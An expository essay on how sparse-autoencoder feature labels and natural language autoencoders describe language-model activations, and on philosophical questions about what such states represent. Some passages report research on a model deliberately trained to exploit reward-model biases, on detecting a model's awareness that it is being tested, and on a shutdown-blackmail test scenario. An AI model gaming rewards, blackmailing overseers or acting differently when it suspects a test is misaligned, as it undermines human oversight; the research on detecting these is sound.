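A feature that responds to particular words can carry over perfectly to a new corpus that uses those words but fail on a paraphrase. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, estimated how many features respond to more than wording. They drew 1,000 features at random from each of several SAEs trained on the model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. For each feature, they gave a language model ten passages from different documents that strongly activated the feature. A feature passed if one concept explained at least six of the passages and no surface rule, such as a fixed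 phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them.

In a standard SAE, only 17.2 per cent of features passed, and in a variant that encourages neighbouring tokens to share features, 16.8 per cent did. In an SAE trained on activations averaged over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens, 34.8 per cent passed. That SAE is one of the researchers' own designs, so they had an interest in it scoring well.

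Some of the other 83 per cent of the standard SAE's features may respond to more than wording. A feature also fails if the judge finds no rule that covers six passages, and the published pass rates don't separate the two kinds of failure. The judge's instructions count named entities as surface patterns, so a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge might fail despite having a clear and useful label. The judge also saw only strong activations, so a pass doesn't cover weak ones.

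A second experiment changed the wording of texts but kept their meaning. The researchers picked the feature in each SAE that best detected backtracking, in which someone revises a plan after meeting an obstacle. They then had a language model write new passages that kept the backtracking but avoided telltale words such as "wait". The feature from the SAE trained on averages detected 66 per cent of these passages, while those from the two token-level SAEs each detected under 5 per cent. The detection threshold let through at most 5 per cent of ordinary documents, so the token-level features did no better on the new passages than one would expect from false alarms.

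The gap between the SAEs probably overstates the advantage of averaging, because the rewriting instructions banned words that had activated the token-level features, which made the test especially hard for those features. But the result still counts against labeling them "backtracking". A more modest label, "words such as *wait* that often accompany backtracking", would give readers a much better idea of where they will fire.

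### What to record with a label

None of these problems makes short labels useless, but a bare word such as "coffee" gives a reader no way to tell whether it applies to the text at hand. A usable record for an invented coffee feature might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model, layer and SAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, an SAE with 65,000 features |
| Label | Coffee as a drink |
| Corpus | English café reviews and news articles |
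| Activation range | Above 0.5: label recall 95%. Below 0.5: 20% |
| Known exceptions | Silent on "mocha", where another feature fires |
| Tests elsewhere | Fired on 9 of 10 new café texts and 3 of 10 medical abstracts about coffee |

The model, layer and SAE belong in the record because a feature number has no meaning without them, and because a late layer may separate senses that an early one doesn't. The corpus belongs there too, so that readers can tell when they are going beyond the evidence. For example, someone who wants to use this feature on medical papers can see from the last row that it will probably miss most mentions of coffee.

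A list of exceptions can never be complete, so the record should also give the number of texts used in each test. Even if the feature had fired on all ten new café texts, its true firing rate on such texts could plausibly be as low as 74 per cent, since a feature with that rate would fire on all ten about one time in twenty.

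## Can longer or differently made descriptions do better?

Recording a label's tested range and known exceptions makes it safer to use, but the label is still only a few words long. Labellers give the same short label to many different features, a problem that is easy to count. Longer descriptions might do better, though much depends on what the extra words say and how researchers check them.

### One label, 101 features

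McCann counted the labels on 722 SAE features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Marks and colleagues had written these labels by hand for their work on circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a task together. The 722 features share 235 distinct labels, and only 129 features have a label that no other feature has. The most common label, "plural nouns", covers 101 features in 18 layers.

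That label could be accurate for all 101 features, but a reader who learns that a model used its "plural nouns" feature still can't tell which one it was. McCann measures this loss in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities, so it takes $\log_2 722$, or about 9.5 bits, to pick out one feature from 722. If *k* features share a label, the label narrows the choice to *k* and supplies

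$$\log_2 722 - \log_2 k \ \text{bits}$$

| Label | Features that share it | Bits supplied |
|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 101 | 2.8 |
| "plural subjects" | 18 | 5.3 |
| "she" | 10 | 6.2 |
| Any unique label | 1 | 9.5 |

Averaged over all 722 features, a label supplies about 6.65 bits. The missing 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven features.

McCann attributes this to short labels, which average three words here. But a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word combinations. Even if only one in a thousand made sense, there would be more than enough to give each feature in a 34-million-feature SAE its own label. Labellers seem to lose more precision by reusing stock phrases than by keeping labels short. The annotators often knew more than their labels convey. They added notes to 70 features, and 39 of these notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except".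 Notes on the "plural nouns" features mention algebra, several languages, and the prediction of "are" and "were".

Counting bits shows only whether labels differ, not whether they are true. Replacing every label with its feature's number would supply all 9.5 bits and describe nothing. McCann therefore also proposes a discrimination score, which tests whether a label separates its feature from similar ones:

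1. Find the eight features whose firing overlaps most with that of the feature under test.
2. For each of these neighbours, draw four pairs of texts. Only the tested feature fires on one text in each pair, and only the neighbour fires on the other.
3. Give a judge the tested feature's label and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
4. Count the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher rating to the right text.

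If an espresso feature and a latte feature were both labelled "coffee", the judge would have to guess between their texts and would score about 0.5. The label "espresso" would score close to 1. McCann has not yet run this test, which would need about 32 times as many judgements as a detection test. A proposal that would be simpler to run is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. But this would cut the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101 even if the label were right every time. Adding a different meaningless word to each copy of the label would restore the score.

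The 6.65-bit figure is not a good estimate for SAE labels in general. It comes from one researcher's preprint and a single collection of features, drawn from circuits for a few tasks. Labels such as "promotes singular verbs" suggest that many of those tasks involved grammar, so a random sample of features would probably share fewer labels. Knowing which layer a "plural nouns" feature is in also narrows the choice to five or six features on average. But the count treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" as different labels, which makes the labels look more distinctive than they are. The reported subtotals also don't match the total of 722, since 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features, less one duplicate, make 746. McCann expects automated labels to be shared even more often but has not measured this.

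### Describing effects as well as triggers

A longer label could also cover what the feature does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Turning it up makes the model write about war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" alone covers both the texts on which the feature fires and its effect on the output. Together, they suggest that the feature promotes "war" as a metaphor, as in "bidding war" or "trade war".

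They compared three sources of evidence for a label:

- **Activating texts.** The labeller reads the snippets on which the feature fires most strongly, as in most automated labelling.
- **Output weights.** The researchers multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for each token. The labeller reads the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
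- **Steering.** The researchers turn the feature up while the model reads 32 random snippets, and the labeller reads the tokens whose scores change most.

In the test of a label as a description of what triggers a feature, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average. In the test of a label as a description of the feature's effects, a judge saw three sets of texts, one generated while steering the feature and two while steering random features. The judge had to pick the set that matched the label, and random guessing would be right a third of the time.

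Labels from activating texts generally did better on triggers, and labels from the other two sources did better on effects, by margins that reached 15 to 30 per cent. Combining all three sources nearly always did best on both tests. The exception was one set of neurons, where the best labels on triggers came from an existing method that wrote several labels for each neuron from activating texts and kept the highest-scoring one.

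But both tests are lenient. The label "coffee" would pass the trigger test for an espresso feature if only one of the five sentences mentioned espresso and the feature didn't activate on the other four. A vague label passes the effects test if it fits better than two random alternatives. So the results are good evidence that a label should mention effects, but they don't show that the combined labels have high precision or recall.

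Another advantage of labels based on effects is that researchers can write them for a feature that has never fired in their sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used such labels to find texts that activated some features previously thought "dead".

### Reading a feature's weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe features without using any texts. They compare a feature's encoder weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ and its direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ with the model's own weights for a token *w*:

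$$\text{recognition}_i(w) = \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_w \qquad\qquad \text{prediction}_i(w) = N(\mathbf{d}_i)\cdot\mathbf{v}_w$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_w$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model, and $\mathbf{v}_w$ holds the weights that produce the token's score at the end. *N* is the rescaling that the model applies just before computing those scores. A high recognition score means the token tends to switch the feature on, and a high prediction score means the feature makes the token more likely to come next.

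They then checked how many features promote a coherent group of tokens. A feature passed only if its ten most promoted tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation of them, and its influence was concentrated on few tokens. One feature that passed promotes "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". On average across layers, 24 per cent of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B.

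These shares depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose. For each of the three criteria, they used the median value in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The spelling criterion also works against features for topics, because related words such as "espresso", "latte" and "barista" are spelled very differently. The other three-quarters of features may therefore still have describable meanings.

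For the features that passed the criteria, the weights predicted real effects. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers removed up to 100 of these features per layer, each at a point where it fired strongly. They compared each removal with that of a similar-sized feature that had failed the criteria. Removing the passing feature had the larger effect on the score of its associated token in 88 to 100 per cent of the pairs, depending on the layer.

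Other features mainly affect attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some make a token draw on a few kinds of earlier token, and others make a token attract attention from later ones. Removing a feature of the first kind typically disturbed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature, and removing one of the second kind typically disturbed it at least nine times as much.

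No topic word could describe such a role. If an attention feature happened to fire on recipes, a labeller who saw only the snippets would probably write "recipes" and miss its function. A better description might be "makes later tokens look back to the start of a list". But the weights show only the most direct effects, on the output and on the next layer's attention, so a labeller relying on them would miss a feature that works through a longer chain of layers.

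### Do better labels make for better steering?

If labels describing when features fire also captured what those features do, SAEs with better labels should be easier to steer with. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, using 90 SAEs of five types, trained on three models. They rated the labels with detection scoring. To measure steering, they amplified 100 features per SAE and had a judge rate whether the output contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

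They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of SAEs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was about 0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The link was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 features active per token, and there was no clear link among those with 520 or more. When the researchers kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the link disappeared.

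This comparison is between whole SAEs, so it can't show how well any one label predicts steering. The steering score also combines a feature's effect on the topic with the coherence of the text. A feature that reliably made the model write about coffee, but in broken sentences, would score badly even though "coffee" described its effect. Still, a high score for predicting when features fire is at best weak evidence of what turning them up will do. This fits the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that well-scored neuron labels were a poor guide to interventions.

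### Coining new words

Some features may be hard to describe because no existing word fits them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued in a 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, that people and machines have different concepts and need new words to communicate them to each other. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word for controlling the length of its answers and another for getting more varied answers.

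A new word could avoid the misleading associations of an existing one such as "coffee". But it would be no more informative than "feature 4,071" until readers learned it from examples, and they may generalise from those examples wrongly, just as a labeller can.

The two words in the demonstration stand for properties that people already understand. The demonstration shows that a model can learn to respond to a new word, but not that people can learn a machine's unfamiliar concept through a new word. A good test would be to teach people a new word using some of the texts on which a feature fires, then see whether they can predict where the feature fires in new texts better than people who have read an ordinary label.

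### Training a model to write the label

Meng and colleagues trained a language model to write labels directly from features' directions. Their SAEVerbalizer gives the model a fixed request for a description and adds a feature's direction to the model's activations while it processes the request. They trained only the later layers to produce each feature's Neuronpedia label. The trained model can label new features without using any texts on which they fire.

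The best version used Gemma 3 27B, trained on 48,000 labels. On three sets of unseen features, a judge found that its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52, 56 and 81 per cent of features. Before training, the same model's labels agreed for less than 3 per cent of features in each set.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a label can agree with Neuronpedia's without being accurate. They trained their model on Neuronpedia labels, so it could repeat the faults of those labels and still score well. It could also score worse when its label is more accurate than Neuronpedia's. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer labels it "forever", which is always the token that activates the feature most strongly. The researchers picked this example to show what their method can add, so it doesn't show how often SAEVerbalizer's labels are better.

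The model can also label combinations of features. When the researchers added the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", it wrote "love of coffee". When they reversed the direction labelled "lessons learned", it wrote "lesson plan". But an SAE feature never fires with a negative strength, so the SAE never uses that reversed direction. The model still produced a sensible-looking label, so a fluent label is not evidence that a feature has a clear meaning.

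A feature's direction also doesn't fully show when the feature fires, because that depends on the encoder's weights and threshold. For the feature that responds to words beginning with S, SAEVerbalizer might correctly write "starts with S", but the direction alone would probably not reveal that the feature doesn't fire on "short".

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in a few paragraphs instead of splitting it into features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA consists of two language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, and works as follows:

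1. The researchers take an activation **h** from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the target model and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, reads a fixed request with the activation inserted in place of one token. It writes an explanation of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads only the explanation. It is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer under study, and a final learned step turns its activation there into an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ of the original.
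4. Training adjusts both models to make the squared distance between **h** and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ as small as possible.

The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by comparing its estimate with the right answer. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. It earns a reward for each explanation it writes, and training makes explanations with higher rewards more likely. In its basic form, the reward is

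$$r = -|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}|^2$$

This reward doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started with plain copies of the target model, the verbaliser produced nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. They therefore added a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed which features a language model would be using to predict the next token. The verbaliser learned to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. During reinforcement learning, a penalty then kept the verbaliser's output close to this style.

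Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{mean}\,|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}|^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,|\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}|^2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start alone scored about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30 per cent of the error from always guessing the average.

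The two models could have developed a private code, in which the wording carried information that no reader would notice. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their passages or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

NLAs take a lot of compute to run. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, and the researchers consider it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

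### How much of an explanation is true?

NLA explanations often contain invented details. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records had the right subject but included a false claim that the passage mentioned a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims.

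The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved. To find out why false claims persist, the researchers deleted one claim at a time from an explanation and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims.

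A false but related claim can evidently help the reconstructor. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king still points to roughly the right subject. The results varied too much between transcripts for this test to be useful for checking individual claims. The test also covered only claims about the input text, which researchers can check against that text. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects are much harder to check.

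Even so, an explanation with some errors can lead to a correct discovery. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA explanations kept describing the user as Russian before anything in the prompt clearly suggested it, so the researchers looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found them.

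In another test, an automated agent had to diagnose a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in its reward system. With SAEs, the agent found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. With an NLA, it found explanations that described the habit as an instance of a known reward-model bias, and it could identify the underlying cause without seeing the training data. This is the clearest case of a longer description supplying information that short labels missed. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its explanations might partly reflect what that model had learned about these biases in training, rather than only the activation being described.

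### Detecting whether a model suspects a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that researchers are testing it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the published example, the model doesn't blackmail him or mention suspecting a test, but an NLA explanation of one of its activations includes the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

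To measure this more systematically, they took 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had another model check whether any of the explanations referred to an evaluation. Among ordinary coding sessions, the check flagged two of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.

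They then tried to change how strongly the model suspected it was being tested. Steering it towards evaluation awareness raised the share of flagged transcripts in all six evaluations tested, and steering it away lowered the share. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

The flagged share is not the probability that the model suspects a test, because it depends heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation independently had a 1 per cent chance of mentioning an evaluation, then the chance that a transcript would be flagged is

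$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

With only ten tokens, it would be about 10 per cent. Sampling can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions.

### Can a description identify a state and still misdescribe it?

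Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that activations encode "Claude's thoughts" and that NLAs turn those thoughts into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that successfully reconstructing an activation from text can't support such a claim. A sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

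In their example, an explanation has two parts: the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, researchers could delete the second part, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction might be just as good. The reward depends only on the quality of the reconstruction, so a false account of the activation's purpose can score as well as a true one.

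The deletion test fits this account because related falsehoods help more than unrelated ones, as we would expect if the reward depends on closeness rather than truth. The objection also applies to the findings about evaluation awareness. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting could have responded in the same way to all the researchers' changes.

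But identifying an activation and describing its role aren't always separate tasks. If an activation contains a plan to end the next line of a poem with "rabbit", mentioning the plan helps identify the activation, and readers can check the claim against that line. The objection is much stronger for claims about motives, such as wanting to soften bad news, because many different purposes could produce the same words.

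The best reply to the objection comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit-related words in the explanation to mouse-related ones, so that "carrots" became "cheese" and "habit" became "house". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, written *R* here, and added the difference between the results to the original activation:

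$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + s\,\big(R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original})\big)$$

The number *s* sets the strength of the change. With a large enough *s*, the model stopped using "rabbit" and ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the change may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions included a rule that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave one even when the user asked for an odd number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. They take this as evidence that the explanation had captured the model's belief about the reward. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and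 the experiment did not appear to replicate on Claude's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits changed the model's behaviour, but they say the evidence comes from the intervention, not from the reconstruction score. The model might also have responded to the added vector as it would to a new instruction that even numbers are penalised.

In the formula, the added vector depends only on the two texts, so it could work even if the original explanation was false. Suppose an explanation wrongly claims that a passage mentions espresso, and someone changes "espresso" to "tea". The difference between the two reconstructions might still push the model towards writing about tea, even though the original activation contained nothing about espresso.

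A control could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could add the same "reward to penalty" vector when the prompt contains no reward rule and the user asks for any whole number. If odd answers became more common there too, the vector would be acting like a new instruction. If the vector changed the answers only when the rule was present, that would be better evidence that the model had represented the reward and that the explanation had described it correctly.

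## What must be shown before a label supports a claim about belief?

A good label predicts which texts make a feature fire, but researchers need more evidence to show what the model believes. Suppose a feature labelled "coffee" fires while an assistant model helps a user plan breakfast, and someone concludes that the model believes the user wants coffee. The label supports only the "coffee" part of that claim. Researchers would need other evidence that the model connects coffee with the user, represents the user as wanting it, and believes that this is true.

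### From a firing to a belief

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes three things researchers might look for inside a model. A concept, such as *coffee*, stands for a thing or a category. A proposition, such as *the user wants coffee*, can be true or false. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or supposing it for the sake of argument.

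A feature may not stand for a concept. Chalmers gives the example of the sycophancy feature that Templeton and colleagues found, which is active when the model flatters someone. People can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even without having the concept, and the same may be true of a model. The feature might then mark a trait of the model. Or the model might have the explicit goal of being sycophantic, and then the concept would be active too. Chalmers doesn't think the published results settle which is the case.

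The label "sycophancy" could describe either a feature for the concept or a marker of the model's own trait. A better test would be to have the model read a neutral report about a courtier who flattered a king, then have it flatter a user. A feature for the concept should fire both times, and a marker of the trait only the second time. It is hard to separate the two using a labeller's snippets, because a model reading a flattering letter is also predicting its next words.

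Even if feature 4,071 stands for coffee, coffee is only a concept, and a concept on its own is neither true nor false. Chalmers points out that *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents *kill humans* and in one that represents *don't kill humans*. A list of active concepts also doesn't show how they are related. If a text gives the home countries of five people, each from a different country, there are 120 ways to match the people with the countries, and the same ten concepts are active in all of them.

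Researchers therefore need to find out how a model connects concepts. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to detect names in a model's activations, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. They could then use the probes to extract propositions such as *Greg lives in Italy*. The method works in small artificial worlds where the researchers know in advance which kinds of proposition to expect, and Chalmers calls it far from open-ended.

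Some features may stand for whole propositions, but there can't be a feature for every proposition. Ten thousand people and ten thousand towns give 100 million propositions of the form "this person lives in this town", which is about three times the number of features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE.

Finally, an assistant can hold different attitudes toward the same proposition. It might believe that the user wants coffee, or suppose so while working out which café would be nearest. If a coffee company trained it to sell, it might have the goal of making the proposition true. The difference matters for predicting what the assistant will do, because an assistant with the goal has a reason to persuade the user unless it already believes that the user wants coffee.

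An inactive feature doesn't show that a belief is absent, either. People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. Chalmers suggests that a network stores such inactive beliefs in its weights, whereas an SAE reads only activations. Some patterns in behaviour may have no corresponding feature. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece unmasks an attack by another. The program could find each of these moves through an ordinary search of possible moves, without any part of it representing "discovered attack".

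### What makes a state be about coffee?

Philosophers disagree about what gives an internal state its content, but Chalmers finds two ideas in many of their theories. One is that a state is about whatever it carries information about, so its content depends on what causes it. The other is that its content depends on how the system uses it, and so on the effects it has. Labels written from activating texts rely on the first idea, and steering experiments rely on the second. The first idea works well for perception, such as a neuron that responds to edges, but less well for abstract concepts such as addition. The second works better for abstract concepts but often doesn't determine which of several possible contents a state has, so theories increasingly combine the two.

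Fred Dretske gave a very strict definition of information. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) sets it out, a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p given the state is 1, under certain background conditions. For a feature and its label, that amounts to a label recall of 100 per cent:

$$P(\text{text fits the label} \mid \text{feature fires}) = 1$$

Even the Arabic feature, at 81 per cent, falls short of this over its whole range. Looser definitions require only a correlation, but correlations are easy to find. When the Arabic feature fires, the text is more likely to be in Arabic script, to mention Cairo and to run from right to left. The feature carries some information about all three, but we wouldn't want to say that it represents all three.

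*Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point about probes. A successful probe shows that a state carries correlational information about something, but not that the state represents it. The paper also notes that cells in the brain's first visual area directly indicate patterns of light on the retina, but the rest of the brain processes their firing as information about objects.

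Some of the labels that looked mistaken earlier may therefore be right. For example, if a feature fires on words such as "wait", but later layers use its activation as a sign that the plan has changed, then "backtracking" might describe its content. Only a study of how the model uses the feature could show this.

Testing whether a model uses information is simple when researchers know what the model should do with it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of grammatical number. After "People", a model will probably predict "are". If researchers edit its representation of the word from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead.

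The best-known case that combines information and use is a network that Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, their probes decoded the state of the board from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probe's output for a square switched from a black tile to a white one, the network's moves changed to fit the white tile.

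Different faults in a label weaken different parts of such a case:

| Fault | What it weakens |
|---|---|
| The feature often fires on texts that don't fit the label | The claim that a firing carries information about coffee |
| The feature is often silent on texts that do fit | The claim that the model isn't processing coffee when the feature is silent |
| The label covers the feature's triggers but not its effects | The claim that the model uses the feature as information about coffee |
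| The label holds only for some texts or strengths | Any of these claims outside that range |

A single label also has to describe both the information a feature carries and how the model uses it. The feature that fires on business competition and makes the model write about war would pass a loose test of information for the label "business competition" and a test of use for the label "war". Passing one test would not be enough to call it a representation of either.

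### A mistake, or a broader meaning?

Beliefs can be false, and a state that can represent coffee must be able to do so when there isn't any. It could never do this if it represented coffee only when it carried Dretske's strict kind of information. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Harding, who proposed criteria for representations in language models, therefore requires information, use, and the possibility of misrepresentation. Chalmers agrees that a theory must allow for error but thinks this requirement does little to determine what a state is about.

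Chalmers notes that the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires on other bridges. If a state means whatever causes it, those firings are not mistakes, because the feature means "the Golden Gate Bridge or another bridge". This difficulty is known as the disjunction problem, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor worked on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a mental state that either dogs or blows to the head can cause. A theory has to explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head".

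Suppose a feature fires 100 times, 70 times on the Golden Gate Bridge and 30 times on other large bridges. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" has a recall of 70 per cent, and "large bridge" has a recall of 100 per cent. The broader label would probably have lower precision, since there are many large bridges on which the feature doesn't fire. But we can't tell from recall or precision whether the model mistook the other bridges for the Golden Gate or correctly recognised them as large bridges. A labeller who writes "Golden Gate Bridge" assumes the model was mistaken without testing whether it was.

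Fodor's answer, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, is that errors depend on correct cases and not the other way round. Other bridges trigger the feature only because the Golden Gate Bridge does, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge would still trigger it if the others stopped. A toy feature shows how this might work:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.6B + 0.6S - 0.5)$$

Here *B* is 1 if the text is about a large bridge, *S* is 1 if it is about San Francisco, and each is otherwise 0. With the threshold at 0.5, the feature fires at 0.7 on the Golden Gate Bridge and at 0.1 on a large bridge elsewhere. Raising the threshold to 0.7 stops it firing on the other bridge but not on the Golden Gate. No threshold stops it firing on the Golden Gate but not on the other bridge, so Fodor's test seems to favour the label "Golden Gate Bridge".

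The result of the test is the same if the weight on San Francisco is only 0.01, even though "large bridge" is clearly a better label for that feature. The Golden Gate then scores 0.61 before the threshold and the other bridge scores 0.60, so a threshold of 0.605 would still stop the feature from firing on the other bridge but not on the Golden Gate. The result does change if we allow changes to the weights. With a weight of −0.6 on San Francisco, the original feature fires on the other bridge and not on the Golden Gate. Fodor was writing about causal laws, not edits to a network, but anyone who applies his answer to a feature has to decide which changes the test allows.

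Looking at what the model writes next may be more practical. Suppose the feature fires on a text about the Bay Bridge, which runs from San Francisco to Oakland. If the model then describes the bridge as orange and leading to Marin County, it has probably confused it with the Golden Gate Bridge, and the firing was an error. If it describes the Bay Bridge correctly, the broader label seems more accurate, though other features may have supplied the correct facts.

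A feature can fire on text that doesn't fit its label without the firing being an error or a sign that the feature has a broader meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the example of asking someone what kind of animal is named Fido. The question makes the person think of dogs, but they haven't mistaken the question for a dog. "Which bridge leads north from San Francisco?" doesn't mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" might fire because the model is preparing its answer. A judge who only checks whether the text fits the label could count this as a false alarm. Poor label recall can therefore make a feature look like worse evidence about the model's processing than it is.

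### When several labels fit

More data can separate some rival labels. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, note that studies of the Othello network give very different results depending on whether researchers describe the board by colour or relative to the player whose turn it is. When Black is about to move, the black tiles are the player's own tiles. If researchers tested a feature only on Black's turns, the labels "black tile" and "own tile" would have identical precision and recall. Testing it on White's turns would separate them.

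W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that some rival interpretations will fit any amount of data. He imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit, its parts are there too. The linguist could ask how many gavagai there are, since one rabbit has many parts. But the linguist has to translate that question too, and can always do so in a way that fits either reading. Quine concluded that when incompatible translations fit all the evidence, there is no further fact about which is correct. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

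Quine's linguist could observe only behaviour, whereas interpretability researchers can record everything that happens inside a model. This gives researchers many more causes and effects to work with, but they still have to interpret what they record. Every text about a rabbit is also about undetached rabbit parts, so no activation profile could show which of the two a rabbit feature stands for. In practice this hardly matters, because the two labels predict the same activations, but it does matter when rival labels make different predictions about untested cases.

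Stephen Stich and others raised a different problem: none of our words may fit. When we say that a dog believes it has buried a bone, we are comparing its state of mind with one we would describe in those words. But a dog knows nothing about skeletons and may not distinguish bones from other things that are good to chew. The less its other beliefs resemble ours, the worse the comparison becomes, and no other English word fits much better than "bone".

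A language model could differ from us at least as much. It has read far more about coffee than any person but has never tasted it. Chalmers accepts that our language may be unable to express some of a system's propositions, and that writing them down might require new notation. The word "believes" may also describe such a system poorly. Chalmers cites Patricia and Paul Churchland's view that belief and desire are crude everyday categories, and expects researchers will need to refine them. He also proposes a broader category of attitudes that don't require a mind, in which even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70.

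### Human belief reports are vague too

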